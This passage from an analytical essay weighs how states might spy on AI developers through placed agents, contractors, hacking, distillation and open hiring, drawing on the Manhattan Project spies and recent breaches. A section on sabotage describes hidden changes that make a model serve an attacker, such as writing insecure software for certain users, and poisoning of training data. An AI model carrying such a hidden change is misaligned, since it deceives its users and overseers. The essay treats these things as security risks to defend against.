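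The Next Web (2026) puts the loss at about four terabytes, based on court filings and the hackers' own claims. It lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. The identity documents are also a worry because the North Korean scheme relies on stolen identities.

It is less clear whether the AI developers lost any secrets. Nolan says the reports that the hackers obtained customers' datasets and details of their AI projects are unconfirmed. The stolen material also included screenshots of contractors' computers, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). A screenshot taken while someone was writing a training task could well show the task. Meta took the risk seriously enough to pause its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's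 *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), which cites Wired.

Nobody has suggested that a disloyal contractor was involved in the breach, so it is not evidence that states place agents among task writers, but it does show how much information a single supplier can hold. Hackers and disloyal contractors also require different defences. Even perfect vetting of Mercor's contractors would not have kept the hackers out, and a contractor could still describe the day's work to an intelligence officer however secure the software was.

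A state that places an agent at a supplier with several customers also doesn't have to guess which AI company will matter. Someone who works on several customers' projects at a firm like Mercor might see a little of what each customer is doing.

### Speed against depth

Remote contracts would appeal to a state with an early deadline. If a remote worker takes six weeks to win each contract and keeps it for Mandiant's median of four months, they could go through 17 jobs in the 95 months that a student needs to reach a first research insight.

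However, a series of short jobs doesn't give the same access as one long placement. The earlier timeline allowed 13 months between a researcher's first day and a restricted project, and 25 months before read access to weights. A worker who leaves after four months would reach neither, and would have to start again in the next job. Contractors are also easy to remove. When Meta paused its work with Mercor, any spy on those projects would have lost access along with everyone else, without Meta suspecting anyone in particular.

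Some agents could still reach secrets during a short stay. Conant and Tilley point out that software developers often need access to sensitive systems and get it on their first day. Chukwu describes an experiment in which researchers invented a finance start-up and hired suspected North Korean workers, who could then take part in reviewing and releasing code. A start-up with a few employees can do little to limit what each one sees, so the experiment is better evidence about small AI companies than about OpenAI or Anthropic. At a large developer, a remote programmer with access to the main code repository might find an ordinary research insight within weeks, as a new member of staff could, but a task writer without that access would not.

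### Countermeasures and their results

Amazon's 1,800 blocked applicants show that screening can stop many impostors, but the figure doesn't include those who got through. Screening failed at KnowBe4. Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024) reports that the company had even confirmed that the person on video matched the application photograph.

In its alert, the FBI recommends in-person interviews and strict checks of identity documents, but warns that North Korean workers increasingly send stand-ins to interviews and even to face-to-face meetings with employers. According to Digi24, companies that tightened their online hiring have already seen workers do this. A meeting is therefore useful only if the employer can later tell that the person who came is the one doing the work.

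Controls that applied after hiring worked better in the KnowBe4 case. The company managed the new hire's laptop, so it could detect the malware and disconnect the machine, and it lost no data because it limited new staff's access. Chukwu recommends the same combination of monitored devices and restricted early access. Restricting early access is hard for an AI developer, though, because a programmer who can't see the code can't do much work.

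Prosecutors have concentrated on the scheme's helpers in the United States. The two men in the April 2026 case received prison sentences of nine years and of seven years and eight months, while eight other defendants remained at large. The Justice Department had earlier announced five guilty pleas and sought the forfeiture of more than $15 million that North Korean hackers had stolen. Conant and Tilley think scrutiny in the US technology sector has probably reduced the scheme's income there and may be pushing the workers towards other industries and countries. That would help AI developers if it lasts, but they are hiring fast and remain attractive targets.

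Identity checks don't catch a spy who uses a real name. A doctor who writes medical tasks for an AI company and secretly reports to a foreign service would pass them all. Against such a spy, a developer can only limit what each contractor and vendor learns. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include supply-chain checks from level 3 of their scale, and splitting information between suppliers at the highest levels. A developer could divide a project among several vendors and not tell the writers which model the tasks are for. This may make the data worse, since experts have more trouble writing a good task when they don't know its purpose.

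## Which route a state would choose

A state can use several routes into a secret programme at once. The Soviet Union did so against the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb between 1942 and 1945. Its sources included physicists who volunteered, a soldier whose relatives recruited him, and one trained agent sent from abroad. This is the closest precedent for spying on a race to build a powerful technology. The race lasted only about three years, less time than most placed agents take to reach secrets.

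### Four spies on the atomic bomb

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist who had fled to England in 1933. Theodore Hall was an American physicist who had graduated from Harvard at 18, and David Greenglass was a machinist in the US Army. George Koval, the trained agent, was born in Iowa and moved to the Soviet Union with his parents in 1932. The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, recruited him when he graduated from a Moscow chemistry institute in 1939.

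| Spy | Began working for Moscow | Reached an American bomb site | First report from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | By 1942 | August 1944, Los Alamos | February 1945 |
| Theodore Hall | Autumn 1944 | Early 1944, Los Alamos | Autumn 1944 |
| David Greenglass | November 1944 | Summer 1944, Los Alamos | January 1945 |
| George Koval | 1939 | August 1944, Oak Ridge | Within months of arriving |

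Hall and Greenglass already worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, when they agreed to help, and each delivered something within about two months. Fuchs was doing bomb research in Britain and, according to the writer Sarah Pruitt, offered to spy before he became a British citizen in 1942. He had therefore been helping Moscow for at least a year and a half when he reached Los Alamos with a group of British scientists. According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the British vouched for him and the Americans accepted their word without further inquiry.

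Koval took about five years to reach secrets. The dates here come from a review of Ann Hagedorn's biography of him in the CIA's journal (CIA, 2021). The GRU trained him to collect American research on chemical and biological weapons, and he reached San Francisco in September 1940. A year later he enrolled in chemistry classes at Columbia University, where physicists were doing early atomic research. The US Army drafted him in February 1943, noticed his ability, gave him technical training and sent him to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. His job monitoring radiation there came with a top-secret clearance and access to the whole site.

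Nobody in Moscow seems to have arranged this. Hagedorn thinks the Army made a sensible personnel decision, and the historian Robert Norris, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*, called the posting "just a lucky hit for the GRU". The Army also assigned Oscar Seborer, another Soviet spy, to Oak Ridge and had moved him to Los Alamos by December 1944, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy*.

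Adding Koval to the five dated placements discussed earlier would lower the minimum for their median only slightly, from 68 months to 67.5. But his time to access is not quite comparable, because he reached secrets that the GRU had not originally sent him to find. If Moscow had started preparing him when the Manhattan Project began in 1942, and he had again needed five years, he would have reached its secrets two years after Hiroshima.

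His access was also short. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he passed information about Oak Ridge to a Soviet contact in the months after he arrived. In June 1945 the Army moved him to Dayton, Ohio, where a plant produced polonium for the bomb's trigger. The Army discharged him in February 1946, after eighteen months at the two sites.

Fuchs was probably worth more to Moscow than Koval. In 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy ranked Fuchs well above the other spies it knew of, but it did not yet know about Koval and did not mention Hall. According to GRU records, Koval supplied plant layouts and production methods that spared Soviet scientists some slow and costly experiments. The historian John Earl Haynes thinks later Russian accounts exaggerated Koval's contribution.

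### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the American plutonium design, in August 1949. Estimates of how much time spying saved range from none to about three years.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that spying saved the Soviet bomb programme at least 18 months. It attributed this to four men, one of whom, the physicist Bruno Pontecorvo, may not have spied before he fled to the Soviet Union in 1950. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without stolen information, which implies a gain of two to three years. Michael Gordin, another historian, doubts that the stolen data saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked it so laboriously, but he accepts that it greatly reduced their uncertainty.

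Holloway's estimate is an informed guess, but it seems the most plausible, since checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, he says the Soviet Union had strong physicists who could have continued without the intelligence, only more slowly.

Some of the most useful information was about what would not work. The Americans built three uranium plants, each using a different process, before they knew that one process, which Fuchs had worked on, was far better. Fuchs also told Moscow about a problem with plutonium that Soviet scientists could not have discovered because they had no plutonium to test. But Holloway says the Soviet Union, like the United States, pursued every path to the bomb, so it can't have avoided all the wasted effort.

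The Soviet Union still needed materials to build an atomic bomb from stolen designs. In August 1945 it did not know where it would get its uranium, and by 1951 the bomb project involved more than 600,000 people, many of them miners. The project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, had first promised a bomb for 1947. A state that stole AI methods but lacked chips would have a similar problem.

### Why AI is a harder target for a slow agent

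Atomic secrets lost their value slowly. In October 1941 a spy in London sent Moscow a British report which concluded that a bomb was feasible. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trick, and with the German army approaching Moscow, nobody acted on the report. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Kurchatov saw it about a year later and still learned that a bomb was much more feasible than he had thought. An AI secret that stayed useful for only seven months would have been worthless after that delay.

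The plutonium design stayed useful even longer. The Americans tested it in July 1945, and the Soviets successfully tested a copy four years later. If AI methods become three times as efficient in their use of computing power each year, a state using four-year-old methods would need 81 times as much computing power as the leader to get the same results.

The Soviet Union also had one goal, a working bomb, and it made no difference that the Americans had improved theirs in the meantime. AI currently has no such end point. A state that copies this year's best model will want next year's too, unless it needs the model for one particular task.

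Koval had planned to spy on something else, but the Army conscripted him and assigned him to the Manhattan Project. The project was so short of technical staff that the Army searched its own ranks for them, and it did little to check their backgrounds. An AI company may choose badly, but it chooses among people who want to work there, so an agent wouldn't be assigned to one by chance, as Koval was.

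Volunteers may also be rarer now. Many educated people in the 1930s and 1940s admired the Soviet Union, and most of the atomic spies helped it out of conviction. No state today seems to have that kind of following among AI researchers. Money might motivate some of them instead, though they are already very well paid.

### Routes that need no agent

Breaking into a company's network is often quicker than any route that depends on a person. In 2023, a hacker took details of GPT-4 from OpenAI's chat system without needing a job there. Hackers can also switch to another company when it takes the lead, while an agent has to go through hiring again.

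*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that unreleased models are the most valuable targets. It cites CrowdStrike's finding that Chinese cyber activity rose 150 percent in 2024, and says some experts think no internet-connected system using commercial products can currently withstand an attack by a state. The CrowdStrike figure covers all industries, so it doesn't show how often AI companies were the target. The article also predates much of the security tightening at OpenAI.

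An intruder mainly gets what people have written down, such as code and internal documents, and misses much of what researchers know about why a method works. An intruder may also be unable to reach weights kept on an isolated network. A placed agent is therefore most useful for getting unwritten knowledge and closely held files, and much less useful for getting the ordinary documents that make up most of what a new employee can read.

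Distillation, or copying a model through its answers, requires even less. In 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its figures don't show how much the answers improved their models.

If copying works well, stealing the weights of a released model is less worthwhile, because anyone who can buy access can obtain part of its ability. Copying works only once the model is available, though, and it reveals the model's abilities but not the methods behind them. A placed agent could still report on models that nobody outside the company can use.

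Copying can also make stolen weights more valuable. The Cipher Brief points out that a company with a stolen model could use it to train smaller, cheaper ones, which would ease a shortage of chips. The company would not need fraudulent accounts, and the developer could not cut it off. Producing millions of answers with a large model would still take some chips, though.

A state can also get its companies to hire a competitor's researchers openly. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy considered Pontecorvo valuable to Moscow both for what he remembered and as a first-rate scientist who could work on Soviet reactors. Nikolaus Riehl, who had produced uranium metal for Germany's wartime project, did the same work for the Soviet Union after 1945 and received its highest civilian honour. Both men could answer questions and adapt what they knew to Soviet conditions, which is help Moscow could not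 have got from stolen documents.

Hiring an AI company's employee is legal if they leave confidential files behind, and it can take months, instead of the years it can take to place an agent. A nine-figure signing bonus is large for a company, but a government that already spends billions on AI could afford a few. But the employee stops learning the old company's methods after leaving, so the state has to keep hiring to stay up to date.

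Excluding people on suspicion can help a rival recruit. In the 1950s the United States, without proof, accused the Chinese-born rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of spying and deported him. He went on to build missiles for China.

All these routes reduce how much an agent adds. Suppose they already supply 70 percent of what an agent would report. With a distant deadline, the placement in the earlier example would then be worth 0.15 instead of 0.50, and a recruitment attempt 0.06 instead of 0.20. The placement would still be worth two and a half times as much, but the state might reasonably decide that neither was worth attempting.

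A state can benefit from using more than one route, because one source can confirm another. Moscow received the plutonium design from two spies, which made it more confident that the design was genuine. Koval's reports also helped it check what others had sent, according to the CIA review. With a second source in 1941, Beria might not have left the British report unused for a year. An agent who only confirmed what hackers had stolen could therefore be worth having, especially if the state would otherwise hesitate to spend billions on a method it couldn't test.

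### Warning of a rival's plans

A state may want to know what a company is about to do even if it never copies anything. For example, it might want several months' notice that a competitor's AI had learned to do most AI research by itself. Such news goes out of date quickly, but an agent who took a long time to place could still report it promptly if they were already there when the event happened.

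Suppose the event is equally likely to happen at any time in the next ten years. A researcher who gains access after one year and stays for five would be there for half of that period, while a recruited employee who stays for two would be there for a fifth. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of getting a warning is 5 percent with the researcher and 2 percent with the employee. With a student who arrives after seven years and is there for the last three, it is 3 percent.

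Neither a downloadable model nor a competitor's answers can replace this kind of information. Hackers who read the leaders' messages could get it, but only if the leaders wrote it down and the company hadn't yet shut the hackers out.

An agent's job determines what they can warn about. Before the first American atomic test, Soviet spies told Moscow that the bomb would use plutonium and that the test would take place around 10 July 1945, six days before the actual date. But Holloway has found no evidence that Moscow knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan, and he thinks Hiroshima took Stalin by surprise. The scientists and soldiers who spied for Stalin knew about the device, but people in Washington decided whether to use it. A researcher at an AI company might likewise know that a model could do something new but not know what the company's leaders, or the government, intended to do with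 it.

### Sabotage and hidden changes

An agent could also damage a company's work or secretly change how its models behave. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls damage to a model's abilities "sabotage" and hidden changes that make a model serve an attacker's interests "subversion". A subverted model might, for example, write insecure software for certain users.

A state that only wants to sabotage a developer steals nothing, so it does not matter how long a secret stays useful. The state also does not need chips or engineers to turn stolen material into a product. A state far behind in AI could therefore gain as much from sabotage as one close to the frontier.

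Sabotage does not always need an agent, however. Banerjee and Aarne say that outsiders can tamper with public data that companies later use for training. Attackers generally need inside access to interfere with the later stages of training, which mostly use private data. Their report opens with a fictional scenario, set in 2028, in which Chinese operatives get in by stealing engineers' credentials, without placing an agent at the company.

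A hidden change also lasts only as long as people use the altered model, and companies now replace their models within months. The agent might have to repeat the change in each new model, and each time a colleague or a test could reveal it. Nobody knows how reliably a hidden change would carry over from one model to the next.

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. However, they thought deliberate degradation of models was unlikely at AI's stage of development when they wrote, partly because they saw no urgent race between the United States and China. They expect that to change as AI becomes more important to weapons and infrastructure. They also note that a state caught sabotaging an American company would risk retaliation. A state might prefer to have an agent in position and use them for sabotage only if relations became much worse. The agent could wait for years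 without losing value if they kept the right job.

### A closed government project

If a government took over the most advanced AI research and moved it to guarded sites, many of the quick routes would close. Outsiders could no longer query the models, remote work would end, and staff might not be free to take jobs elsewhere. The project would still need experienced researchers and would probably hire most of them from existing companies. An agent who had already worked at one of those companies for several years would be an obvious candidate for recruitment.

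The slow route has the advantage on timing here, because an agent already working at a company could transfer to the project within months, if they passed the government's checks. A student chosen on the day the project was announced would probably arrive too late, as Koval would have done if Moscow had waited until 1942.

Any one agent is unlikely to succeed. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of such a project, a 10 percent chance that a given placement gets into a company, and a 50 percent chance that an agent there then transfers to the project. Each placement then has a 1 percent chance of reaching the project. The chance that at least one of ten placements reaches it is about 8 percent, assuming their results are independent if the project exists. A government that expected the project to decide who led in AI might think that chance worth the expense.

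The checks could ruin the plan, as the CIA's polygraph did for Shriver. An agent under a false identity would have more to hide than one on a directed career with a real name and a real doctorate. The Manhattan Project hardly checked Koval, but a government with more time and his case to learn from would presumably check more thoroughly.

### Which states would wait

States differ in their ability to place an agent and in what they could do with the agent's information. The table's record column comes from cases already discussed. The other columns are inferences, because no state publishes its plans for spying on AI companies.

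| State | Known record | People it could send | Main need | Likely preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Shriver and Ji; many trade-secret prosecutions | Many trained AI researchers | Newer methods and more chips | Quick routes, with some placements of ready researchers |
| Russia | Koval; illegals; allegedly Cherkasov | Good scientists, experienced intelligence services | Warning, or a way to disrupt others | Hacking, with a few patient placements |
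| North Korea | Remote workers at hundreds of companies | Trained programmers | Money | Remote jobs |
| Gulf states | Saudi Arabia's recruitment inside Twitter | Fewer specialists, but money to hire them | Skilled staff and access to technology | Open hiring and recruitment of employees |

If East Germany's experience is a guide, China has the most to gain from research insights, because its companies are only months behind. But those companies will also soon find many of the same methods themselves. Placing a student makes little sense as a way to get the insights of the next few years. It makes more sense as a precaution in case of a closed American project, and China could take that precaution while using every faster route.

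A large pool of AI researchers would make it easier for China to find someone qualified, but it is not evidence that China has asked any of them to spy.

Russia has the longest record of slow placements. The CIA review calls Koval's case "a textbook case of the benefits of long-term thinking", because the GRU had a network in New York ready to support him years before he found anything important. If the US account of Cherkasov is right, Russian services have also spent more than a decade on a single agent, so they may be willing to wait longer than others. But Russia would have more trouble using what an agent stole, since it appears to have no AI company comparable to DeepSeek or Moonshot, so warning and sabotage would suit it better than copying.

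North Korea needs money now, and its remote workers earn it within weeks. A long placement at an AI company would occupy a good programmer who could be earning wages elsewhere, and the country would struggle to find enough chips to use what the agent learned. The main exception would be a stolen hacking ability, which North Korea could use in the cybercrime it already makes money from.

The Gulf states differ, and the public record is mostly about Saudi Arabia. Saudi officials used people who already worked at Twitter to get information about critics, not to steal technology. A rich state can also invite researchers to work for it, buy shares in companies and pay for computing power. The Alfozan case doesn't change this assessment, since prosecutors have said they know of no evidence that he acted for a foreign government.

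### Whether better security encourages placements

If companies make hacking harder, states should become more likely to use people instead. NPSA makes this argument about recruiting employees, and it could also apply to placed agents. But better security can also include stricter checks on staff, which would make agents harder to place.

The next example applies the earlier formula to invented numbers, with a deadline 12 years away. One hacking attempt has a 60 percent chance of giving a year's access, but better network defences reduce that chance to 10 percent. Stricter vetting and monitoring halve the chance of success for recruited employees and placed agents, and make a placement take a year longer.

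| Option | Present security | Better network defences | Better defences and stricter vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking attempt | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Recruitment attempt | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Placing a ready researcher | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Training a student | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Better network defences alone make placing an agent the best option, as the argument implies. If vetting also becomes stricter, placing an agent is still the best option but loses at least half its value, so the state may decide that it is not worth doing.

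With a deadline three years away, however, recruiting an employee and placing a ready researcher are each worth 0.20 once network defences improve. Stricter vetting then reduces the recruitment attempt to 0.10 and the placement to 0.05, because the extra year uses up half the time the agent would have had. The student route is worth nothing in any of these cases. A company that expects the next few years to be decisive therefore has good reason to make newcomers wait, although this would not address the risk from employees who already have access.

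The history of atomic spying after the war gives some support to this. Monsanto, which ran the polonium plant, offered Koval a civilian job that would have kept him in Dayton, but he turned it down. Security checks were getting stricter, and the CIA review says that Monsanto's would no doubt have found the lies he had told the Army. He left the country in October 1948, and the FBI didn't start looking for him until 1954.

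The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wrote in April 1951 that, as far as anyone knew, no spy had stolen American atomic secrets since mid-1946. Stricter checks may be only part of the reason. A Soviet cipher clerk, Igor Gouzenko, had defected in Canada in September 1945 and exposed a spy ring, and many wartime staff had left the project. Some spies may also have gone undetected.

Secrets continued to leak from Britain in the same years. Fuchs returned there in 1946, became head of theoretical physics at Britain's main atomic laboratory and passed on its work too. He returned because his wartime posting was over, not because American security had tightened. But his case shows that a state can get much of a secret from a partner of its target that has weaker checks. For AI, that partner might be a supplier such as Mercor or a smaller company that hires researchers from the leading ones.

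Stricter vetting of new hires also makes existing agents more valuable and new placements less so. A student whom a state chose in response to today's improvements would face the checks used in 2034, while an agent who joined a company in 2024 may already have passed the only check that matters. A company can reduce that advantage by checking current staff again before moving them to more sensitive work, the kind of check Koval chose not to face.
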